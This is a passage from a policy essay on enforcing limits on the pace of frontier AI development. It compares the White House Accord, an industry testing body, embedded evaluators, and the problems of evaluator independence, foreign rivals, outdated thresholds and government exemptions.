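In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei's second essay adds that it called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Outside audits could make breaches easier to detect, but the Accord lets companies decide how to respond to an unfavorable audit. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force.

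*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. FINRA has this power because the law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. Without such a law, an AI standards body could fail a model, but the developer could leave and release it anyway.

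Testing before release would also miss most of the danger in the running example, because a company can use a model to speed up its research for months before selling the model, or never sell it. The FRONTIER Act, a House of Representatives bill that OpenAI supports, would deal with this better by requiring leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process.

This table places the proposals among the links of enforcement:

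| Proposal | Who observes | Who determines | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Embedded evaluators, by law | An agency or the testers it licenses | The agency can block the model |
| Anthropic's own steps | METR's evaluators | Anthropic | A 14-day wait after each new frontier model |
| OpenAI's principles | Undecided, with perplexity as one measure | Undecided | Developers should not pass the threshold |
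| White House Accord | Internal and outside auditors | Company boards, mainly | No legal penalty |
| Standards body | The body's own testers | The body | Undecided |

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants companies to be required to fix what testers find, and she wants channels for reporting failed tests to people outside the company. Most of the proposals improve observation first, probably because companies can accept more inspection without giving up the decision about whether to act on the results. The main exception is Amodei's legislation, the one proposal that needs an act of Congress.

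### Can anyone keep the judges independent?

A company may gain influence over the body that judges it, especially when few people have the necessary skills and they move between the two. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Karpf's objection applies to anyone who sets the limit, because the leader could choose the one its competitors would find hardest to meet.

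METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for its work. It still needs Anthropic's permission for access. A law could give evaluators a right of access and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no company could punish an unfavorable finding by dismissing them. Evaluators could still hope for a job at the company later.

Requiring approval from two separate bodies would also help. If a company has a 20 percent chance of improperly influencing each one, it has only a 4 percent chance of influencing both, assuming the chances are independent. But two bodies would also reject more safe models. If each wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, together they would reject 19 percent under the same assumption. That may be acceptable when the danger is catastrophic.

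Requiring prior approval offers little protection when the regulator wants to please the company, because the regulator can approve the company's request. Publishing the reasons for each approval would make such favoritism harder to hide.

### Would a limit only help rivals abroad?

Companies outside a country's jurisdiction could ignore its limit on the pace of AI progress and catch up. How soon depends on each side's pace. Suppose the restricted companies lead by nine months of normal progress and work at the limit of twice the normal pace. A foreign rival working at three times the normal pace gains one year of normal progress each year, so it catches up in nine months. At 2.5 times the normal pace, it takes eighteen months. A rival that stays below the limit never catches up, even if no law applies to it.

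The objection therefore becomes serious only once foreign developers move faster than the limit. It also applies less to a developer that has proven its safeguards, since the example would let that developer go faster. Amodei would combine a slowdown with export controls on advanced chips to China and would seek an agreement with the Chinese government. He welcomed a White House plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this is much more limited than an agreement to slow down.

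A law could also suspend the limit if a foreign developer exceeded it. Domestic developers would then not be held back alone, but the provision would have the same weakness as Anthropic's old escape clause, because the people who want to go faster would be the first to announce that a rival had exceeded the limit. Lawmakers could require an independent body to confirm the rival's pace before lifting the limit. Measuring the pace of a secretive foreign company would be even harder than measuring Anthropic's from the inside, so the body might often be unable to confirm it. The law would have to specify whether the limit stays in place in that case.

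### Thresholds that go out of date

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research several times since 2024, and a number fixed in a statute would be much harder to correct. In June, Amodei complained that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation moved very slowly (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). If a law takes eighteen months to pass and companies work at twice the normal pace, they will make three years of normal progress before it applies.

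A ratio stays useful longer than a fixed test score because it doesn't assume a particular level of ability, but it needs a baseline. If regulators updated the baseline to the most recent year, a company that doubled its speed every year would always appear to be moving at only twice the baseline speed. After three years, it would be moving eight times as fast as at the start. The law should therefore fix the baseline period, even though evaluators will find it harder to compare new models with those from years earlier.

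Legislators could leave the technical details to an agency but make them easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, the agency could lower a threshold immediately, but raise it only after six months' notice and with an outside panel's agreement. Companies would object that the agency would then need half a year to correct a threshold it had set too low. A right to appeal to the panel within a few weeks would limit the damage from a badly drawn threshold without letting the agency give way quickly to pressure.

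A waiting period is less likely to go out of date than a rule based on a model's abilities, because it is set in days. Even so, 14 days is a much larger share of the time between models for a company that trains a new one every three weeks than for one that does so every six months.

### When a government wants the forbidden capability

The government that enforces a prohibition may be the hardest party to restrain. A model that speeds up AI research could also speed up work on weapons, cyberattacks and codebreaking. OpenAI writes that countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems. An agency that answers to the president would find it hard to block a training run that the armed forces were waiting for. Officials could avoid an open conflict by never making the finding that would trigger the prohibition, as the State Department did with Egypt.

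Enforcement designs differ in how much they depend on the federal government. An independent body holding a deposit, or a citizen with the right to sue, can act without an official's permission. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further, which would let a state act against a developer when the federal government would not. But a federal government that badly wanted the developer's model could keep the evidence secret or pass a law exempting its own projects.

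It may be better to include a narrow exception for the government from the start. The president could authorize faster research on a particular project for a limited period, but would have to notify Congress in writing and accept evaluators with security clearances. Like the waiver available after Niger's coup, this exception would make an honest finding easier and preserve the rule's meaning for everyone else.

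However, the exception would cover some of the most dangerous uses, and other countries would have little reason to believe the project was limited. They might start their own in response. A domestic law cannot solve this problem, because only other governments can penalize a state that exempts itself, and they would first need a way to verify what its data centers were doing.
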